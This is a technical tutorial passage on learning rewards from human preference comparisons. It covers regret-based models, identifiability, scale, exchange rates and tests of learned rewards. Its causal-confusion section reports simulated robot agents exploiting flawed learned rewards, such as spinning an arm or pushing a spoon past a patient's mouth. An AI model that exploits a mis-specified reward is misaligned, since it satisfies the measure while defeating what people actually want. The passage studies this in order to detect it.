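$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} g(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

$g$ is the reward if people compare partial returns and the optimal advantage if they compare regret. The algorithm fits $g$ the same way in both cases, so when people compare regret, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, even though its user calls the result a reward.

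In the row of cells, every step has a reward of −1 because the person dislikes only delay. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, which wastes one step and requires another to undo it. A reader who mistook these advantages for rewards would conclude that the person dislikes moving left.

The same thing can happen with the passenger, whose weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake.

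| One minute of driving | Reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, on the best route | −0.2 | 0 |
| Hard brake, needed to avoid a collision | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hard brake, unnecessary | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Smooth, but a wrong turn adds five minutes to the trip | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The necessary brake has an advantage of zero because every alternative was worse, not because the passenger found it pleasant. The wrong turn has the lowest advantage, although nothing unpleasant happens in that minute. The advantage measures how good each decision was, given everything that could follow. To find out what the passenger values, one would also have to know which alternatives were available and where they led.

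An advantage also depends on the environment. If the goal moves to the left-hand end of the row, a reward of −1 per step still describes what the person wants, but an agent that follows the old advantages goes the wrong way.

### When the mistake does harm

An agent that uses the exact optimal advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. In every state the best action has an advantage of zero and all others have a negative one, so the highest possible return is zero, and the agent gets it by always choosing the best action. Knox and colleagues note that this is a form of potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to each reward. It can also speed up training, because the reward immediately indicates whether an action was good. In 100 gridworlds, agents learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward.

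But comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the constant. Adding 1.5 to both values in the row of cells gives 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. These values predict the same answers, but an agent can now earn 1 every time it steps away and back, so it never finishes. If a constant is subtracted instead, an agent that ought to keep patrolling a building might end the episode to avoid further penalties.

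Knox and colleagues predicted agents' behaviour from the highest total reward they could earn on any loop, a segment that starts and ends in the same state. They expected a positive total to make agents avoid finishing and a negative one to make them try to finish. In 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, they compared agents that maximised the fitted function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest fitted value in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the better agent was the one they had predicted from the loop totals.

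One remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing with zero-reward steps, and to include some of these steps in the compared segments. In the experiments, this brought the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Taking the action with the highest fitted value avoids the problem completely, because adding a constant to every action's value doesn't change which one is highest.

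However, that remedy is only safe if people judge by regret. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward. Moving to the bad state gives zero reward, but every action there gives a reward of −1. A person who compares the partial returns of single steps prefers moving to staying. An algorithm that treats this preference as a judgement about decisions will infer that moving is optimal and send the agent to the bad state.

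### Skill, luck and mistaken beliefs

People can judge by regret only if they can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route in the delivery game hard to see, and regret still predicted the answers better. But the participants had learned the rewards and practised the game, whereas someone comparing clips of expert chess may have little idea which moves were best.

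The regret model also makes odd predictions when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, so the model predicts that a person will prefer a clip in which the gamble loses to a clip of the safe action, but many people would probably choose the safe clip.

If people did judge by regret, though, their answers would be more informative. A person who compares partial returns and never makes a mistake prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these answers don't show whether the agent should gamble. A person who compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited answers about every pair of segments, the regret model always determines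 which policies are optimal, while the partial-return model sometimes doesn't.

This proof assumes that the person understands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy consider someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. This person may prefer a clip in which the robot moves to the left edge. An algorithm that assumes preferences reflect regret, and that uses a correct model of the grid, infers that the person values the left edge itself.

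Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a segment by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_H),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The algorithm fits $r$ and $V$ together, so $r$ can represent the person's goals and $V$ their beliefs. In the example, the left edge gets a high $V$ but no extra reward.

The table gives the probability of preferring the first segment. The row shows how the three models differ when the person's beliefs are correct.

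| Comparison | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 4 → 3 or 5 → 6 → 7 | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 → 4 → 3 or 1 → 2 → 3 | 50% | 98% | 50% |

Regret and bootstrapped return differ only in whether the starting point counts. Participants in the delivery study gave it about half the weight that regret requires. Designers should include pairs with different starting points, because if every pair in this row started in the same cell, the answers would fit rewards of −1 with the correct $V$ just as well as the advantages 0 and −2 with $V$ equal to zero everywhere.

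Marklund and Van Roy proved that fitting the bootstrapped return recovers people's goals even when their beliefs are wrong, assuming, among other things, that people compare the futures they imagine following each segment. The method also works if people compare partial returns, since $V$ can then be zero. But if people judge by regret and have wrong beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals.

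All the experiments used simulated people. Two of these people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot for 25 cells. Comparing segments that end in the same state speeds up learning because $V$ cancels out.

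### Learning a policy or action values directly

Fitting the regret model also takes a lot of computation. Each adjustment to the reward may change the optimal policy, and therefore the regret of every segment. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a collection of policies computed in advance, but fitting was still slow and the loss sometimes jumped.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by learning the policy itself. They assume that the ideal policy balances reward against randomness. For such a policy,

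$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The algorithm puts this expression into the regret model and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's answers. In the row of cells with $\alpha = 1$, a policy that steps towards the goal with probability 0.88 and away with probability 0.12 predicts the same 98% preference as before. The undetermined constant is no longer a problem, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

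On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods and ran 1.6 times as fast. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks. But it outputs only a policy, with no explicit reward function.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that Hejna and colleagues treat every segment as if optimal behaviour would follow each action, even if a careless driver produced the segment. The paper therefore defines regret using the expected return of the policy that produced the segment. Other researchers are extending the original method. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) extends it to learning safe policies from recorded data.

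*Inverse Preference Learning* also does without a reward network, but assumes that people compare partial returns. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after each action, and calculates the reward that this function implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is its estimated value and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In the row of cells with $\gamma = 1$, a step towards the goal from cell 5 implies a reward of −5 − (−4) = −1, and a step away implies −7 − (−6) = −1. Readers can therefore still recover step rewards. But if people judge by regret, these implied rewards are again advantages.

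The method needs a penalty on large implied rewards, because otherwise they can keep growing without changing the predicted answers. On four datasets with human answers, removing the penalty lowered the average score from 70 to 20. On the human-labelled datasets described earlier, the method averaged 79 for locomotion and 79 for the robot arm, while the retuned memoryless reward network averaged 88 and 80.

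### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also encourage people to follow a preference model, rather than look for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They aimed to change how people compare segments without changing what people want.

In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each segment's partial return, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Nobody told those who saw the numbers to use them, but their answers moved closer to the corresponding model's predictions, and the fitted rewards generally led to better driving. This shows only that people can be influenced. The same displays couldn't be used to learn an unknown reward, because calculating the numbers requires that reward.

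The researchers then taught ten people to work out partial return and another ten to work out regret, and compared them with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the intended model. Training in regret also improved the fitted rewards, but training in partial return produced comparatively poor ones. A designer who wants step values that describe likes and dislikes may therefore have to accept a worse agent.

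When people trained on the delivery game then compared segments from a new spaceship game, only the training in partial return carried over. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the method was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some models and settings but not others. In all these experiments, the researchers told people what the rewards were, so it is unclear whether people could apply either rule to their own preferences.

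## What the learned weights can and cannot tell you

Logistic regression estimated the passenger's weights as −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake. We can't conclude from the data that braking matters four times as much as time to this passenger, or that a hard brake bothers them only mildly. Some quantities are identifiable, meaning that no other value would produce the same preferences, but others remain undetermined however many answers people give.

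The following procedure avoids the most common misreadings:

1. Write down the unit of every feature, and don't rank features by the size of their weights.
2. Divide one weight by another to get an exchange rate, because the overall size of the weights also depends on how consistently the person answers.
3. Check whether the compared segments differed in length and in where they started and ended. If they didn't, don't interpret the rewards of single steps.
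4. Check which features varied independently, and interpret features that moved together as a group.
5. Give each exchange rate with an interval.
6. If the answers leave a conclusion open, report its range over all the rewards that fit.

These steps assume that people compare segments by their summed rewards. If people judge decisions instead, the fitted numbers are advantages.

### Scale and noise

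Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, the probability of choosing trip A over trip B is $\sigma(\beta\,w^\top x)$, where $x$ is the difference in features. Doubling both of the passenger's weights raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.69, but so does doubling $\beta$, so you can't tell which changed from how often the passenger chooses A. In both cases one hard brake is as bad as 4 minutes, because multiplying both weights by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

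Raw weights are therefore a poor way to compare people. A second passenger with fitted weights of −0.4 and −1.6 may have stronger feelings than the first, or may have paid more attention to the questions.

The noise can also differ between situations. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper about training language models, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give each prompt its own noise scale $q$ and divide the difference in reward by $q$. Choices then determine only that ratio.

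Noise leaves the exchange rate between two features unchanged only if it is the same for both. The passenger's weights came from one question about time and another about braking. Suppose hard brakes are difficult to spot in the clips, so that $\beta$ is 0.5 for the braking question and 1 for the time question. The share choosing the smoother trip falls from 69% to 60%, the fitted weight on braking halves to −0.4, and one hard brake appears to be worth 2 minutes instead of 4. A question that trades the two features against each other avoids this problem, because a passenger choosing between four extra minutes and one hard brake would pick each half the time at any level of noise.

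### Thresholds that fix the scale

Sometimes the scale itself matters, for example when a designer wants to know whether a trip is good enough and not just better than another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds judgements of single options to the comparisons. In its model, a person's opinion of an option varies around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\nu$, and both can differ between options. Comparisons alone cannot fully determine these values, because adding a constant to every $\mu$, or multiplying every $\mu$ and $\nu$ by the same positive number, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. The plain Bradley–Terry model leaves only the constant undetermined, because it assumes a fixed amount of noise.

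The extra judgements, which they call anchors, record whether an option exceeds each of two fixed thresholds $t_1 < t_2$. These could correspond to "acceptable" and "good". The probability of exceeding threshold $k$ is

$$p_k = N\!\left(\frac{\mu - t_k}{\nu}\right),$$

where $N$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $z_k = N^{-1}(p_k)$, this gives two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

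$$\nu = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \nu z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −5 and −3, and a passenger rates trip A at least acceptable 84% of the time and good 16%. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so $\nu = 1$ and $\mu = -4$. If the shares were 69% and 31%, $\mu$ would still be −4 but $\nu$ would be 2. We can therefore use anchors to distinguish a less consistent passenger from one with weaker preferences.

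However, the scale's meaning depends on the thresholds. Setting them at −10 and −6 would double every number, and two passengers may disagree about what is "acceptable". In their experiments on real preference datasets, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting scale reflects the standards built into those models.

Knowing how strong a preference is can also fix the scale. In the model of Khorasani and colleagues, the passenger's preference for trip A over trip B exceeds $m$ reward units with probability $\sigma((R(A) - R(B) - m)/q)$. If this probability is 0.60 for $m = 0$ and 0.35 for $m = 1$, the log-odds are about 0.4 and −0.6. They differ by $1/q$, so $q$ is about 1 and the difference in reward is about 0.4. A single margin is not enough, because many pairs of $q$ and reward difference would produce the same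 probability.

More generally, they prove that known margins determine the scale if and only if the margins can't be reproduced by giving each option a number and subtracting. Here the same pair has margins of 0 and 1, but subtracting the two options' numbers gives only one value. In practice, though, a rating such as "much better" has no known value in reward units. They also warn that their fitted noise scale may reflect an unclear task or errors in their own models, as well as uncertain judges.

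### Units

If the designer measures time in seconds instead of minutes, the passenger's time weight becomes −0.0033, 60 times smaller, and every prediction stays the same. The ratio of the braking weight to the time weight changes from 4 to 240, but the tradeoff is the same because 240 seconds is 4 minutes. "Braking matters four times as much as time" is therefore meaningless unless the units are given, as in "one hard brake is as bad as 4 minutes."

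Multiplying each weight by how much its feature typically varies shows which feature influences choices more. If trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and hard brakes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the products are 1.0 for time and 0.4 for braking. Time therefore accounts for more of the difference between these trips, although a single hard brake is worse than a single extra minute. On a route where travel time varies little, braking could account for more of the difference, even if the passenger's preferences were the same.

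Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with a driver who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency, which has the larger weight. In their road-network experiment, they divide each measure by its total on the costliest route to bring the scales closer together. This makes the weights easier to compare within one network, but also makes them depend on which routes the network contains.

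### Constants and potential shaping

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the return of a segment with $H$ steps by $cH$. If both segments have the same length, the increases cancel. If one has 10 steps and the other has 14, adding 0.1 per step raises the longer one's return by 0.4 more, as much as the difference between trips A and B.

For the passenger, each step is a minute, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes the time weight. Adding 0.1 changes it from −0.2 to −0.1 per minute, so a hard brake is worth 8 minutes instead of 4. Clips of equal length contain no information about the time weight, so they can't provide this exchange rate. They also can't show where zero is, so a positive reward for a step means only that the person likes it more than steps with lower rewards, not that they like it.

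Potential shaping, which adds the change in some function $\psi$ of the state to each reward, is harder to notice because it changes different steps by different amounts. Without discounting, these changes telescope over a segment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\big] = \psi(s_H) - \psi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the values at the endpoints remain. Any two segments that share a start state and an end state therefore gain or lose the same amount.

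Suppose $\psi$ is 0.5 for every kilometre the car has covered. Every trip along the same ten-kilometre route gains 5, so the passenger's choices between them don't change. But a smooth minute that covers two kilometres now scores 0.8 instead of −0.2, while a minute at a red light still scores −0.2. Someone looking at the rewards of single steps would conclude that this passenger enjoys driving fast. To rule this out, the designer should include clips that cover different distances.

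### What different kinds of data determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. They assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, and later rewards that count less than earlier ones. For noisy comparisons, they also assume the Bradley–Terry model with a known $\beta$. In every row of the table, the rewards of steps that can't occur are also undetermined.

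| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Nothing else |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | The scale; in some environments, any change that preserves the signs and order of the step rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The scale and the same kind of shaping, possibly more |
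| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The scale and the same kind of shaping |
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Comparisons of segments determine so much because the theorem allows any pair, including a single step against an empty segment. If a person prefers the single step with probability $p$, its reward is the log-odds of $p$ divided by $\beta$, which leaves no constant or potential undetermined. Real studies rarely include such comparisons. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length, but the examples above show that the constant is again undetermined when the segments compared have equal lengths.

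Noisy answers contain more information than perfect ones because error rates show how strongly people prefer one option, not just which one they prefer. But this extra information comes entirely from the assumed link between strength of preference and error rate, and people's mistakes may follow some other pattern.

Choices between lotteries provide information about the size of differences in return without relying on the passenger's mistakes. Trip C takes 22 minutes and has two hard brakes, so its return is −6.0. An error-free passenger would be indifferent between taking trip B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of trip A and a 20% chance of trip C. This shows that the difference in return between A and B is one fifth of the difference between A and C, whatever the scale.

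Whether an undetermined part of the reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues call a use tolerant of the ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Computing the best policy in the same environment tolerates most of the kinds of ambiguity they list. An exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons of segments, which show only which of two outcomes is better and so don't determine whether a risk is worth taking.

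Using the reward in a new environment is more demanding. Suppose that braking on a wet road brings the car to a safe stop 90% of the time and makes it skid 10% of the time. A reward of 0 for stopping and −10 for skidding averages −1, as does a reward of −1 for either outcome. An expert's full table of action values would fit both rewards, because action values average over outcomes. On ice, where braking causes a skid half the time, the first reward averages −5 and the second still averages −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from action values, or from anything computed from them, including demonstrations, can have any average for actions whose effects have changed. Comparisons of segments can distinguish the two rewards if people see both outcomes, but they contain no information about skids if nobody saw one.

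Their proofs also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each kind determines something the other doesn't. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data leave similar things undetermined in a single environment.

### Features that move together

If a horn sounds at every hard brake and at no other time, the passenger's answers determine only the combined weight of −0.8.

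Perfect overlap is rare, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Suppose two features have equal spread, and the answers are about equally uncertain whether or not the features are correlated. If the correlation between the feature differences is 0.95, the standard error of each weight is 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation, but the standard error of their sum is smaller. We can therefore estimate the combined effect well even when we can hardly estimate the separate effects.

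Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method first learns what each value means from comparisons labelled with exact preference strengths, then learns each agent's weights from its behaviour. One of their tests uses a road network with 714 segments and the values of sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (lower on fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time). They simulated travellers with ten different sets of weights, each of whom always took the best route. The method learned the meaning of the values almost perfectly. The table shows some of the learned weights, and its last column shows how often the learned reward ranked random pairs of routes as the traveller would.

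| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 100% |

The learned rewards led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, but the weights differed. The first traveller's true weight on sustainability is zero, while the learned weight is 0.15. The ratio of comfort to efficiency is about 0.5 in the true weights and 0.9 in the learned ones. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that cars in the network use less fuel on faster roads, so sustainability and efficiency tend to rise and fall together and one can substitute for the other. The combined weight of the two was learned more accurately, at 0.60 compared with a true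 value of 0.67.

In the other test, simulated firefighters balanced only two values, professional caution and saving lives, and the method recovered all the weights to within about 0.002. The firefighters also sometimes chose inferior actions, more often when the loss was small, so their behaviour, unlike the travellers' perfect choices, contained information about the size of their preferences. Real people's weights may be harder to recover than either group's, because all the agents were simulated and followed the assumed linear form.

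Designers can check for overlap before collecting any answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, with $p$ features and exact preference probabilities, comparisons among $p + 1$ trajectories are enough to determine a linear reward. The feature differences must meet the same full-rank condition as in logistic regression. Trips A, B and C satisfy it. Their returns give two equations,

$$6w_{\text{min}} - 2w_{\text{brake}} = 0.4, \qquad -2w_{\text{min}} - 2w_{\text{brake}} = 2.0,$$

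and subtracting the second from the first gives $8w_{\text{min}} = -1.6$, so the weights are −0.2 and −0.8. With real answers, differences that only just meet the condition produce very uncertain weights. The remedy is to find trips on which the features diverge, such as a slow road with low fuel use, or to treat the two features as one.

### Exchange rates and their uncertainty

An exchange rate doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it combines the uncertainty of two weights. In the driving fit, 100 answers determined each weight. The standard error of a weight is one over the square root of the curvature of the loss:

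$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \times 5^2}} \approx 0.045, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.69 \times 0.31 \times 1^2}} \approx 0.22.$$

These are about 23% of the time weight and 27% of the braking weight. For the ratio $\rho = w_{\text{brake}}/w_{\text{min}}$, a standard approximation gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\rho) \approx |\rho|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_{\text{brake}})}{w_{\text{brake}}^2} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_{\text{min}})}{w_{\text{min}}^2} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_{\text{brake}}, w_{\text{min}})}{w_{\text{brake}}\,w_{\text{min}}}}.$$

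The covariance is zero here because each question varied only one feature. The standard error is therefore about 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 minutes, and the rough 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 minutes. Both weights are clearly different from zero, but 200 answers are too few to tell whether a hard brake is worth two minutes or six. Ten times as many answers would narrow the interval to between 3.1 and 4.9 minutes.

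The approximation treats the interval as symmetric, but it is asymmetric because a small change in an already small time weight changes the ratio a lot. Fieller's method for ratios instead keeps every rate $\rho$ for which $w_{\text{brake}} - \rho\,w_{\text{min}}$ is statistically compatible with zero. For the same data, it gives 1.7 to 8.2 minutes. With a Bayesian fit, one can compute the ratio for each sampled pair of weights and report the middle 95% of the ratios.

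If only 55 of the 100 people had chosen the shorter trip, the time weight would have been −0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. The exchange rate would be 20 minutes, but Fieller's method would give no upper limit, because the passenger might not care about time at all. In that case, it is better to report the two weights with their units and intervals.

A useful report for the actual data would be: "One hard brake is as bad as about 4 extra minutes (95% interval 1.7 to 8.2), estimated from 200 answers about trips that differed by five minutes or one hard brake." Describing the trips matters because a linear model applies the same rate everywhere, while the answers cover only small differences. The interval describes the pooled answers of many people, and an individual passenger's rate may lie well outside it.

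### When many rewards fit

Most algorithms return one of the rewards that fit the data, often an arbitrary one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend deciding first what question the reward should answer, then choosing the answer whose largest possible error, over all rewards that fit, is smallest. When the answer is a single number, the method finds the lowest value $m$ and the highest value $M$ that any fitting reward gives, and reports

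$$\frac{M + m}{2} \quad\text{with a worst-case error of}\quad \frac{M - m}{2}.$$

The questions answered without error narrowed the passenger's exchange rate to between 3.75 and 4.5 minutes per hard brake. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 4.125 minutes, which is off by at most 0.375 minutes.

In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. She values always steering right 0.39 more than always steering left, but six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, only narrow this difference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be off by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes negative numbers, the feedback doesn't determine which way of steering Alice prefers, and a single fitted reward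 would not show this uncertainty.

Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, error-free comparisons alone would not fix the scale of the reward, and a preference could be arbitrarily strong. Their guarantee also requires the true reward to fit all the feedback, which a single wrong answer can prevent. When the aim is to report a whole reward function, the most robust choice may not fit the feedback, because the rewards that do fit can form an irregular set whose middle lies outside it.

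### What incomparable pairs reveal

So far, every answer has expressed a preference or indifference. But a passenger might say they can't choose between two trips because one is faster and the other smoother. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* removed such pairs from the data. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat "incomparable" as a fourth possible answer that indicates a conflict between objectives.

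In their model, each trajectory has a separate score for each objective. Let $\delta$ list the differences in these scores between two trajectories. Each answer gets a strength, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that strength:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Equal | $a$ |
| Incomparable | $b + g\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2}$ |

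Here $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, and $a$, $b$ and $g$ are constants that describe the person. The square root measures how much the objectives disagree.

Suppose the passenger has two objectives, time at −0.2 per minute and comfort at −0.8 per hard brake, with $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $g = 0.5$. Trip A is 1.2 worse than trip B on time and 1.6 better on comfort. The model predicts "incomparable" 42% of the time and "A is better" 19% of the time. When A is compared with trip C, which is worse than A on both objectives, the model predicts "incomparable" 24% of the time and "A is better" 43% of the time.

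Drago and colleagues prove that sufficiently varied answers determine the sum of the objectives exactly. For the passenger, this sum is the familiar reward with weights of −0.2 and −0.8. Incomparable pairs add information about which features pull against each other, but they determine the amount of conflict only up to scale. Doubling the disagreement between the objectives and halving $g$ leaves every probability unchanged:

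| | Per minute | Per hard brake |
|---|---|---|
| True first objective | −0.2 | 0 |
| True second objective | 0 | −0.8 |
| Alternative first objective | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Alternative second objective | +0.1 | −1.2 |

Both versions have the same sums and predict the same answers. But someone who read the alternative version literally would think one of the passenger's objectives is to brake hard. Drago and colleagues suggest fixing $g$ at or above its true value, which prevents this exaggeration but makes the objectives look more alike than they are.

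With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which one comes first. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit, even if $g$ is known. The probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and on their spread, and differences of (2, −1, −1) have the same sum and spread as differences of about (0, 1.7, −1.7). In the first case, one objective improves while the other two get worse, whereas in the second, one objective doesn't change. Giving three objectives learned this way names such as "safety" or "comfort" would therefore be a mistake.

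The extra answer also makes learning harder. The loss is no longer convex, and a reward with $k$ features needs at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences. For ten features that is 55, compared with ten for an ordinary linear reward. The designer also has to know the number of objectives in advance. With two objectives, if $g$ isn't set too low, a policy that is best for some weighted sum of the learned objectives is also best for some weighted sum of the true ones. However, the learned objectives may not lead to every good compromise.

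The evidence so far consists of proofs and a small simulated example. Real people may also call two clips incomparable because the clips are unclear or the question is ambiguous. The model would treat these answers as conflicts between objectives, so designers should offer "I can't tell" as a separate option.

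## Testing an interpretation

If a passenger dislikes a hard brake as much as four extra minutes of travel, we can predict how they will choose between trips they haven't compared yet. The usual test is to hold back some of the passenger's answers and count how many the learned reward predicts correctly. This test can miss serious errors, because the held-back answers are usually about the same kind of behaviour as the answers used to fit the reward.

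### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a learned reward function relies on a feature that merely accompanies what the person cares about. Tien, He and colleagues studied it mainly in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a patient's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

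The researchers started with an agent that was already good at the task and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones, so the trajectories ranged from very good to very poor. A simulated judge used the true reward to compare every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new agent on the learned reward. The table shows the results for 52,326 comparisons.

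| Task | Held-back answers predicted | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun. Joint speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the network's reward rose a little with speed. An agent can spin much faster than the recorded ones did, and at those speeds the small effect produces a high score. In Feeding, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so the network could predict the answers from the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth, and agents trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

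More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with the smallest dataset to 60% with the largest. They made little difference in the other two tasks.

The network's inputs included distractors, features that don't affect the true reward. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and the force applied at the joints, so the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates are all distractors. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors the researchers removed. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there is the signed distance, which the true reward uses in a different form.

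Tien and colleagues found several other causes of failure. When the judge made mistakes on about 3% of pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the agents became much worse. When the reward network had no input describing the food, agents in Feeding succeeded only 4% of the time, because they brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. In Itch Scratching, the network had all the measurements it needed but failed to combine them. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added one feature indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

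Later work found similar failures, such as Kalra and Brown's reward for a flashing screen in Beam Rider. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) tested five small domains with gaps or misleading correlations in the training data. Accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further pairs of the same kind contained no information about those situations.

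### What to check

The following checks run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|
| Predict held-back answers, including some about behaviour from a different source | Accuracy drops on the new source |
| Change one feature and hold the rest fixed | The reward responds to something the person ignores, or keeps rising past the person's ideal value |
| Simplify the reward, then plot it | A pattern remains that the person doesn't recognise |
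| Fit the reward again with different data or a different method | The two rewards disagree even after removing differences in scale and shaping |
| Compare the reward's ranking of varied trajectories with the person's | Reversed pairs, especially ones with serious consequences |
| Train an agent | The agent scores higher than good behaviour does, but the person dislikes what it does |

### Changing one feature

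One can see how a neural network's reward responds to a feature by varying that input over its range or by computing the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes with each input. Tien and colleagues computed gradients at every step of a trajectory. In the Feeding task, the gradient for one component of the distance to the mouth was almost constant, whereas a correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

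A small gradient can still matter if the agent can change the feature a lot. Suppose the reward rises by 0.02 for each unit of joint speed. If speeds in the recordings vary by 5 units, speed changes the reward by at most 0.1, which is easy to overlook. But an agent that reaches a speed of 200 gains 4. One should therefore multiply the gradient by the range of feature values an agent could reach.

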